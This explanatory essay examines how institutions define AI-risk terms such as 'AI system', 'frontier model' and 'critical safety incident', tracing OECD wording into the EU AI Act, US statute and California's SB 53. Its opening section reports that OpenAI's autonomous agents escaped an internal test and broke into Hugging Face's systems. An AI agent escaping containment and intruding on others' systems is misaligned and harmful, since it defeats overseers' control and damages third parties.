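# Who Defines the Technical Terms of AI Risk

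## How a definition becomes binding

Rules about AI risk depend on a few technical terms, such as "AI system", "frontier model", "incident", "capability threshold", "evaluation", "risk" and "superintelligence". Standards bodies, government testing institutes, AI companies, researchers, legislatures and heads of government all define these terms, often differently, and whose definition applies can matter a good deal.

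In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI chose to announce that the attackers were its own agents, which had escaped from an internal test. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report every "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Yet in August an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The answer depended on the single clause that lists what counts as a critical safety incident.

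### Where the force comes from

A binding definition is one that someone must follow because a law, contract, standard or published commitment attaches consequences to it. Statutes are the clearest example. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" by the computing power it uses in training and a "large frontier developer" by its revenue as well. Both must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the revenue threshold determines which frontier developers can be penalized. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to impose them.

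Someone also has to read the words first. If the Office of Emergency Services reads the incident clause narrowly and the Attorney General never sues, the narrow reading is in practice the definition. (The Attorney General has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack, so the official's view in August may not be the last.)

A law can also adopt a definition from elsewhere by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. SB 53 does this in an unusual way. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer may then declare that it will follow the federal text instead. California then treats compliance with that text as compliance with its own reporting rules and a breach of it as a breach of state law, so a developer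 can face a state penalty for breaching federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

An executive order reaches different people, the officials who work under whoever signed it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that it also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Federal employees who ignore such an order answer to their superiors, but companies are free to keep writing "AI" on their own websites. A later president can revoke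 the order with a signature.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California also issued an order that month directing state agencies to develop AI safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations appeared in November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would shift responsibility for setting baseline safety standards from the companies to the state. Newsom could commission these recommendations by order, but turning them into duties for private companies will mostly take legislation.

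The European Union has a softer mechanism, the harmonised standard. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a technical standard that fills in the general requirements of a law such as the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show by other means that it meets the law, which tends to be more expensive and less certain. If it fails to meet the law, it is penalised under the law itself. Companies therefore adopt a harmonised standard's definitions largely because doing so is convenient, which can be enough to make those definitions binding in practice.

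Contracts bind only the parties who sign them, but a government buying AI services can write its own definition of "incident" or "evaluation" into the tender and refuse to deal with any supplier who rejects it. A supplier who breaks the terms faces damages, termination or the loss of future business. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a privately negotiated definition could override the statutory one for that developer.

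Companies also bind themselves. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such measures are still voluntary, so a company that breaks its commitments answers to its staff, customers and critics. California, by contrast, requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Breaching its own framework can cost the developer up to $1 million. The developer may change the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

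The arrangement has already led to a dispute. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation and called the relevant language in its own safety framework ambiguous. Courts commonly read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it is unclear whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. SB 53 directs them only to construe the act itself liberally to serve its purposes.

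That leaves habit, which has no legal force. A researcher who uses "AI model" in an unusual sense risks little more than confusing a reviewer. But habit matters because people who draft binding texts borrow wording that is already in use. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of the two terms. Most of the official definitions came from a few sources, chiefly a 2019 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a standard university textbook. Some of the textbook's phrasing now appears in binding texts.

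### Who writes the definitions

The institutions differ most in whom they admit and in what they can do to someone who ignores them. ISO and IEC are the two main international standards organisations, and they work jointly on AI. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency with no voting members, but it belongs with them because of what it publishes. The speeds below are rough figures for what is typical.

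| Institution | Members | Procedure | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Experts draft; national bodies comment and vote | Often about three years | None; laws and contracts may adopt the text |
| CEN-CENELEC | European national standards bodies | Experts draft, sometimes at the Commission's request; public enquiry; national vote | Usually several years | None; a harmonised standard brings a presumption of compliance |
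| NIST | Federal staff | Staff draft, invite public comment and publish | Months to about two years | None; guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it |
| OECD | Governments, mostly of wealthy democracies | Expert groups prepare a text; governments agree by consensus | Years | Peer pressure only |
| National safety institutes | Government scientists and officials | Internal research and testing, often by agreement with developers | Weeks to months | Generally none over developers |
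| AI companies | Executives and staff | Internal decision | Days to months | Over their own staff and users; a state may enforce their commitments |
| Academic researchers and venues | Anyone whose work passes review | Peer review, then citation | Months; days for a preprint | None |
| Legislatures | Elected members | Committees, amendments, votes, usually an executive's signature | Months to years | Penalties, through agencies and courts |
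| Heads of government | One officeholder and advisers | Signature | Days | Over executive agencies |

SB 53 is an example of the process in the legislative row. Newsom vetoed a broader predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024 and convened an expert working group, which published its final report in June 2025. Legislators were still amending the definitions in early September 2025, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The process took a year, and supporters and opponents could comment on the text for much of that time. A company can change its own framework in an afternoon without consulting anyone outside. Slow procedures leave a record of who wanted what, which becomes important once someone asks whose interests a definition serves. They don't necessarily produce better definitions, since a committee can spend three years agreeing on something vague.

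Most of the institutions in the table cannot punish anyone. They matter because the few that can are short of technical staff and time, so they borrow definitions from the others.

### Concepts, tests and proxies

Definitions also differ in how much they leave to the reader's judgment. A conceptual definition describes what kind of thing a term refers to. SB 53, for example, defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Most people in the field would recognise what the Legislature had in mind. But the definition doesn't specify how broad the data set must be, so two honest readers could disagree about whether a model trained only on chemistry papers qualifies and have no way to settle it.

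An operational definition supplies a test or measurement that anyone can use to decide whether a term applies. Sun and colleagues proposed operational definitions of "model" and "system" for AI built on neural networks. The model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them. The system consists of the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A customer who retrains the parameters therefore changes the model, but one who rewrites only the interface does not. The distinction matters legally because the EU's AI Act places different duties on those who provide models and those who provide systems. Such precise definitions can become outdated sooner, because they are tied to today's neural networks and a different technology would need a different test.

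Sometimes the property that legislators care about is too hard to measure, so they set a proxy threshold based on something else. SB 53 counts a foundation model as a "frontier model" if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This number stands in for a property named elsewhere in the statute, being "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it covers models at that frontier.

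The same passage explains fairly well why a legislature would settle for a proxy. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training begins if the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A direct test of ability fails the first criterion because nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas developers can budget computing power in advance.

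A binding definition can become outdated as the technology changes. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to answer a question. California counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not for answering questions, so two models could have the same official count and quite different abilities.

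### Copying, conflict and capture

Propagation happens when institutions copy or adapt another institution's definition. This saves effort and lets a company follow one rule in several places, but it also spreads any mistakes in the wording. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, so any gap in the clause that let the Hugging Face hack go unreported now exists in all three states.

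Two definitions of a term conflict when they classify the same event differently, even if both come from the same institution. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" once for reporting and again, slightly more broadly, for whistleblower protection. A theft of model parameters that damages only property meets the second definition but not the first.

A definition is captured when the parties it should constrain, or a political patron, shape it to serve their own interests. Nobody announces capture, so an outsider has to infer it from who drafted the text, what changed between drafts, and who benefited from the change. Lobbying alone is weak evidence of capture, because everyone lobbies.

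In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), analysed a draft that covered every developer above the computing threshold and let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. The committee proposed a revenue floor of $100 million to spare small startups. By September, according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the floor had risen to $500 million and the maximum penalty had dropped from $10 million to $1 million. The Attorney General had also lost the power to redefine the term, and the Department of Technology would instead make recommendations to the Legislature. The committee wrote that the whole package of changes was meant "to address opposition concerns". The opponents included two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress,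 while Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weakened after industry lobbying.

Developers with revenues between $100 million and $500 million benefited by escaping the duty to publish a safety framework, and the industry as a whole gained a definition that only a new act of the Legislature can change. Still, an ordinary political bargain could produce the same result, and some of the wording became stricter. The July draft set the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, and the final text lowered it to more than 50, which covers more events. Companies' interests also change. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked for a stronger law, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it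 once fought*.

On this evidence, industry pressure clearly shaped who counts as a large developer. The charge of regulatory capture looks stronger for the lost rulemaking power than for the revenue floor. A higher floor can be justified in the public interest because it spares smaller firms a burden. Losing the rulemaking power is harder to justify because it makes the definition slow to update in a fast-moving field.

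Even a definition free of capture may be a poor one, and outsiders need some reason to trust it. An institution has epistemic legitimacy when outsiders have good grounds to accept its definition as well founded, whether or not it has the legal power to impose it. An institution can have one without the other. The International AI Safety Report is not binding, although more than 100 experts guided it and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. A president can change the vocabulary of an entire government without consulting a single researcher. Theories of legitimacy differ on whether expertise, fair procedure or the consent of those affected provides good enough grounds.

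## The definition of "AI system" and how it spread

Many AI laws start by defining an "AI system", because the duties they set for such systems don't apply to software outside the definition. Most of the official definitions draw on the 2019 OECD paper and the textbook from which the OECD took its basic picture of AI.

### From a textbook to the AI Act

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose third edition appeared in 2009, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe AI in terms of agents. An agent perceives its environment through sensors, and its program chooses how to act on that environment through actuators, such as motors. Some agents also have a "model", by which Russell and Norvig mean knowledge of how the world works. A household robot could use its model to predict that the milk in a closed fridge is going sour, but the rest of its program would decide whether to throw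 the milk out.

An OECD expert group turned this picture into policy language. The group had over 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to an OECD background note (2024). Its report, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, uses "AI system" and "intelligent agent" for the same thing. Sun and colleagues show the report's main diagram next to the textbook's, and the two are clearly similar.

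The report contributed to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which 42 countries adopted on 22 May 2019, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019). The Recommendation defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that serves "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". It adds that such systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy".

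Other institutions soon borrowed from the OECD's definition. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act kept the phrase "human-defined objectives" but replaced "machine-based system" with "software" and tied the definition to a list of techniques in an annex. ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard for AI published in 2022, uses "engineered system" instead and refers to the expert group's report in an annex. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework combines the two phrases as "engineered or machine-based system" and credits both the OECD and ISO/IEC. The OECD also reused its picture of an AI system in a 2022 framework that helps governments classify AI systems.

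By 2023 generative AI had made the original text look dated, so the OECD revised it and published a reason for each change. It replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones because the objectives of a system like ChatGPT aren't written into its code. The system acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and changed "real" environments to "physical" ones, arguing that virtual environments are real too. It added "adaptiveness after deployment" to cover systems such as voice recognition that adjust to a user's voice. The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum in March, and the EU's final AI Act uses nearly the same wording as the revised text.

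| Text | What an AI system is | Objectives | Outputs | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "machine-based system" | "human-defined" | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual" |
| Commission proposal, 2021 | "software" | "human-defined" | "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "the environments they interact with" |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | "engineered system" | "human-defined" | "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" | (no mention) |
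| NIST, 2023 | "engineered or machine-based system" | "a given set of objectives" | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual" |
| OECD, revised 2023 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual" |
| AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual" |

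The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions. The Commission's proposal adapted the OECD's 2019 text and included the word "content" two years before the OECD added it. ISO/IEC 22989 also had the word by then, so the EU was not the only possible source. The OECD wrote that an update would be strategically timely because it could align the definition with rules being prepared in the EU and Japan, which would reinforce the OECD's position in AI governance.

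Two outside reports, CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* and Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*, also said that the new text was likely to end up in the AI Act. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the act a month after the OECD's vote. They kept even the phrase "infers, from the input it receives", and their main change was to move autonomy and adaptiveness into the same sentence as the rest of the definition.

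### How far it spread

Sun and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure this. For the academic half of their review, they searched three databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. After they removed duplicates and papers on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, 896 papers remained, and 37 of those met their criteria. They collected the more than 80 official definitions by hand, mostly from EU, US and Chinese documents and from international bodies. Across both halves, they counted 83 instances of definitions for "AI system" and related terms and 43 for "AI model" and related terms, with some instances counted twice.

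NIST and ISO/IEC cite the OECD, so their definitions almost certainly draw on its work. For the other definitions, Sun and colleagues rely on similarities in the text, and they acknowledge that they could not always tell who had copied whom. They read some paywalled standards only in excerpts and searched for academic work only in English.

The OECD claims, in its guidance for companies on responsible AI, that the AI Act, NIST's framework, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Council of Europe's AI convention all adopt its definition, refer to it or deviate only slightly from it. Lists like this can overstate how far the definition has spread. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen et al., 2026), a handbook for US lawmakers, lists Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making among the documents that used the OECD's 2019 definition. But the Canadian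 definition it quotes covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers" and shares almost no wording with the OECD's.

### The American statute

The main statutory definition of AI in US federal law, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), comes from the wording of the OECD's 2019 Recommendation. Congress enacted the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The definition's first sentence, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022), matches the Recommendation almost word for word, with "artificial intelligence" in place of "AI system".

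The second sentence has a different source. It describes AI systems as perceiving environments, abstracting those perceptions into models, and using the models to "formulate options for information or action". None of this is in the Recommendation's definition, but the expert group's report has a very similar passage. Congress seems to have combined the two OECD texts.

Congress changed the OECD expert group's wording slightly in the statute. The expert group allowed for models built "manually or automatically", whereas the statute mentions only analysis "in an automated manner". An expert system, in which programmers write down a specialist's rules by hand, could therefore count as AI under the OECD definition but arguably not under the statute. The statute also leaves out the OECD's sentence about autonomy.

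A rival definition was already in force in the defence authorisation act of August 2018, which lists five alternative descriptions of AI, including systems "designed to think or act like a human" and systems "designed to act rationally". These two probably come from Russell and Norvig too, since their first chapter sorts definitions of AI by whether a machine thinks or acts, and whether it does so like a human or rationally.

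Federal agencies still use both definitions. Adams and colleagues found the 2020 definition in six executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump between 2023 and 2025, and Trump's 2026 order on "super intelligence" also relies on it. But the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office refer to the defence definition instead.

Congress has not followed the OECD's revision either. The definition in the U.S. Code (2024) opens with the same words as before. Adams and colleagues want Congress to update it because the current text doesn't mention generating content, adapting after deployment or varying levels of autonomy. They concede that it arguably covers generative AI, since such systems produce text by making predictions. The phrase "human-defined objectives" may cause more trouble as AI agents increasingly set their own intermediate goals.

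### What came along with the words

Institutions that copied the definition also inherited the OECD's uncertainty about what a "model" is. In the textbook, only some agents have a model. The expert group made the model part of every AI system and defined it as an "actionable representation of all or part of the external environment". A separate "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. The OECD's 2022 framework merged the two for simplicity. Its text still described a model as a representation, but its diagram put the model where the operational logic had been.

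By the 2024 memorandum, the OECD was using "model" mainly to mean "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences". It even counted the decision rules produced by "model-free" reinforcement learning as models, although researchers call the technique model-free because it doesn't use a model in the textbook's sense.

The OECD was following changes in the technology. A language model starts out as a model of the text it learned from. Its developers then train it further to be helpful and inoffensive, which makes it represent that text less accurately, but people still call it a model. Sun and colleagues conclude that "model" now refers to the part of a system that does the reasoning, whether or not it represents anything.

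It was also unclear what counted as part of a "system". According to the expert group, an AI system consists of sensors, operational logic and actuators, and people can serve as sensors or actuators. Under a strict reading, a program that calculates credit scores would be an AI system only in combination with the bank employee who approves the loan.

None of this matters much in a recommendation. The OECD acknowledged in its memorandum that people interpret "model" differently, and it deliberately left liability aside. The AI Act can't leave liability aside, because a provider's duties depend on whether it supplies a general-purpose model or a high-risk system. Yet the act doesn't define "AI model" as a separate term. Under a recital in its explanatory preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, but the recital doesn't specify where the model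 ends.

AI companies don't distinguish clearly between "model" and "system" either. OpenAI and Anthropic used to publish "model cards" describing their models and now publish "system cards", while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters outside the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model with 3 × 10^24 operations, and a software company builds a recruitment tool on it. The AI Act classes such tools as high-risk. A staffing firm buys the tool, fine-tunes the language model on its own hiring records, and adds a filter that hides every applicant who scores below a cutoff. It then sells the altered tool to other employers.

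Fine-tuning changes the trained parameters, so it changes the model under the operational definition that Sun and colleagues propose. This could make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the proxy threshold in the Commission's guidelines, a modification may create a new model if it takes about a third of the original training compute, which is 10^24 operations in this case. Fine-tuning on hiring records might take 10^20, a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the firm would not become a model provider.

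The filter is a simple rule with no trained parameters. It changes the system but does not change the model. The firm becomes the provider of the high-risk system if it makes a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the act. The filter may well qualify, because hiding applicants from the recruiter weakens the human oversight that the act requires. Fine-tuning could qualify too, because the model is part of the system.

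The firm could therefore take on a full set of provider duties by writing a few lines of code, but no model-provider duties by retraining the model. That may be right for this tool, but Sun and colleagues point to evidence that light fine-tuning can remove a model's safety guardrails, and such fine-tuning would fall below a compute threshold.

The example is harder to classify if the filter is itself a trained classifier. Sun and colleagues are not quite consistent about this case. In their table of components, a filter with trained parameters can belong to the model, but in their legal discussion they treat output filters as part of the system. They could resolve this with their rule that several trained parts form one model only if they cannot do their work separately. A classifier that can screen applications on its own would then be a second model inside the same system.

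Courts have so far decided cases without a precise boundary. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers, who have appealed, argued that the language model they had licensed could already write such material. The court looked instead at how they had written the app's instructions to the model and configured its safety constraints. Sun and colleagues say their definitions would lead to the same result, which suggests they would help most when the facts are less clear.

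US and European authorities targeted different parts of Clearview AI's facial recognition system. A US settlement restricted access to the company's database of faceprints but placed no limits on its recognition algorithm, while European regulators objected to the whole process, from collecting the photographs to matching them.

### The EU-US glossary

The EU and the United States also tried to agree directly on vocabulary. In 2023 a working group of officials and outside experts published the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, with 65 terms. For many terms, it gave an EU definition, an American one and a joint version.

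The working group left out any term that legislators were still debating, to avoid interfering. An annex lists 41 of these terms, including "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm", "incident", "provider" and "substantial modification". The glossary covered "big data" and "deep learning" but hardly any of the words on which legal duties depend.

After a public call for comments drew 34 contributions, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published a second edition in April 2024 that added 13 terms and amended 24. The new edition adopted the OECD's revised definition of "AI system" word for word and called a model "a core component of an AI system". The experts took the lack of comments on 24 of the original 65 terms as a sign of emerging consensus, though with only 34 contributions it could equally reflect indifference.

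Four of the 13 additions came from the list of postponed terms, but "risk", "harm", "incident" and "provider" remained undefined. There appears to have been no third edition, and the Council's ministers do not seem to have met since. The glossary was never binding, and the two sides ended up using a definition of "AI system" that both had already accepted at the OECD.

### Why the OECD's text succeeded

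The OECD definition may have spread because it came early. The OECD calls its principles the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and governments that later needed a definition had already signed one. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20 also welcomed principles drawn from the text, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But timing does not fully explain the spread, because the American defence definition was nine months older and stayed mostly American.

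Vagueness probably also helped the OECD definition spread, because a government that endorses "varying levels of autonomy" has not committed itself to any particular level. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson criticised the definition as vague in 2022, as Adams and colleagues note. The Commission's list of techniques was more precise, and EU legislators dropped it. But the defence definition is at least as vague as the OECD's, so vagueness doesn't explain why the OECD definition spread and the defence one didn't.

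People from other institutions also took part in the OECD's work. The OECD names Irina Orssich of the European Commission as a member of its expert group, and she later worked on the EU-US glossary. The chair of ISO/IEC's AI committee contributed to a subgroup, and an official from the US National Science Foundation helped to lead one. This overlap meant the wording could easily spread to other institutions, though a membership list can't show that any particular person took it there.

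Governments may also have agreed more readily because the OECD cannot penalise anyone. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI had far more member states behind it and was no more enforceable, but its definition, which calls AI systems "information-processing technologies", is not part of the main line of descent that Sun and colleagues trace. UNESCO's most obvious disadvantage was that it adopted its definition two years after the OECD.

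Two comparisons can't prove much, but they suggest the OECD succeeded because it was the first body to get many governments to agree on a text. The vague wording and its weak powers made agreement easier. The 2023 revision then kept the text usable when the EU needed a final version.

Companies took part in the process, but there is little sign that they captured it. The expert group included staff from Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI, alongside trade unionists and privacy advocates. Adams and colleagues report wide industry support for the definition, and a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI recommended it to lawmakers in 2023. Yet a broad definition brings more of these companies' products under regulation. They gained a uniform definition, which is very useful to a firm that sells in dozens of countries.

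### Whether agreement is worth the ambiguity

The OECD argues that a shared definition makes rules compatible across borders. A company can determine once whether its software counts as an AI system, and regulators can compare findings. Vagueness at the definition's outer edge also matters less because the AI Act attaches many of its heaviest duties to narrower categories. A spam filter and a hiring tool may both be AI systems, but the Act classes only the hiring tool as high-risk.

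Sun and colleagues reply that open-ended wording suits a voluntary text but becomes a problem once a law attaches duties to it. Even when countries use the same definition, their courts may read "autonomy" differently, and no higher court can reconcile them. The wording also stays the same only if everyone updates it, and Congress has not done so.

The OECD has the better argument for leaving "AI system" somewhat vague, because the term mostly settles whether a law applies at all, and a somewhat fuzzy boundary is tolerable there. Vagueness is much harder to defend in the line between model and system, because that line determines which company has which duty. Leaving it vague also didn't produce much agreement, since the OECD itself used "model" in several senses. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Commission could draw the line in its guidelines on the AI Act without changing the shared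 definition. They expect their own version to hold for at least five to ten years, so the Commission would have to revisit it.

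## How "frontier model" went from research papers into law

Legislators who want to regulate only the most powerful AI models need a name for them and a way to identify them. They took "foundation model" from a 2021 research paper and "frontier AI" from a 2023 one. They mostly identify the models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

### Two names

The term "foundation model" is older than "frontier model". More than 100 researchers at Stanford University coined it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) to describe a change that had begun around 2018. Developers had started to train one large model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and adapt it to many tasks instead of building a separate model for each. The paper defines a foundation model as any model trained "on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people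 can adapt "to a wide range of downstream tasks". In self-supervision, the training exercises come from the data itself, such as predicting a word that has been hidden.

The group considered several other names. "Language model" was too narrow, because some of these models handle images, and "general-purpose model" didn't convey that the models were unfinished and needed adapting. They also liked that "foundation" suggested stability and safety, though they admitted they could not tell whether these models were a trustworthy foundation.

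Other researchers objected to those overtones. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis asked why anyone would choose such a grand name after such an admission. Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air" because nothing tied their language to the physical world. The Stanford group's best defence is that "foundation" means only that other people build on the model, which they do even when it is unsound.

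Two years later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the Stanford term to define a narrower one, "frontier AI", in *Frontier AI Regulation*. It covers "highly capable foundation models" whose abilities could be dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They chose "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They left out narrow systems, such as one that designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws would suit those better.

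Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The companies had something to gain from the definition, because it arguably excluded everything they were selling at the time. The authors thought no broadly capable model yet had abilities dangerous enough to qualify. But they also called for compulsory registration, discussed licences for frontier models, and warned that relying on companies' expertise could bias regulation in the industry's favour. Licences would have burdened these companies, but might also have kept out smaller rivals.

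### From danger to rank

In July 2023, the month the paper appeared, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That November the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", a line that Bengio and colleagues quote to explain the focus of their report.

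The meaning of "frontier" had already shifted. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adopts the UK government's definition, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" and doesn't mention danger. The word then spread through official and industry titles, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit and the Forum's brief on "frontier AI safety frameworks", both of which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites.

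Later definitions also depend on how models compare with each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The paper's own definition covers models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

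Under the definition that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, there might be no frontier models, but under the UK's there is always at least one, because some model is always the most advanced. "Frontier" is also more flattering than "potentially dangerous", which may help explain why companies adopted the word so readily.

### The legal definitions

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Parliament's draft used the term "foundation model", which negotiators replaced with "general-purpose AI model". The final definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still contains the Stanford phrase "self-supervision at scale". To meet it, a model must display "significant generality", perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently,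 and fit into a variety of downstream systems.

The act puts heavier duties on a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This wording is very close to the UK's phrase, and EU negotiators reached their agreement a month after the Bletchley summit. The similarity suggests that they copied the phrase, but doesn't prove it.

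Few people could apply that test directly, so Article 51 of the act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, unless shown otherwise, when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

Providers of models classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against adversaries, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market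 access* (2026).

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation models" instead of "frontier models". It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the models' safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California then used the same number in SB 53, which treats a developer as a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins a training run of that size. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

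New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different test, applying to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it into line with California's law. Gluck found in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the two laws now have identical scopes apart from a few qualifiers. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities engaged in academic research.

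| Law | Term | Operations | Training that counts | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | "dual-use foundation model" | More than 10^26 | Not specified | A lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| EU AI Act | "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" | More than 10^25 (a presumption) | All training before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | Commission may designate other models |
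| California, SB 53 | "frontier model" | More than 10^26 | Original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Revenue above $500 million for a "large" developer |
| New York, RAISE as amended | "frontier model" | More than 10^26 | As in California | As in California, plus a link to New York and an exemption for universities |

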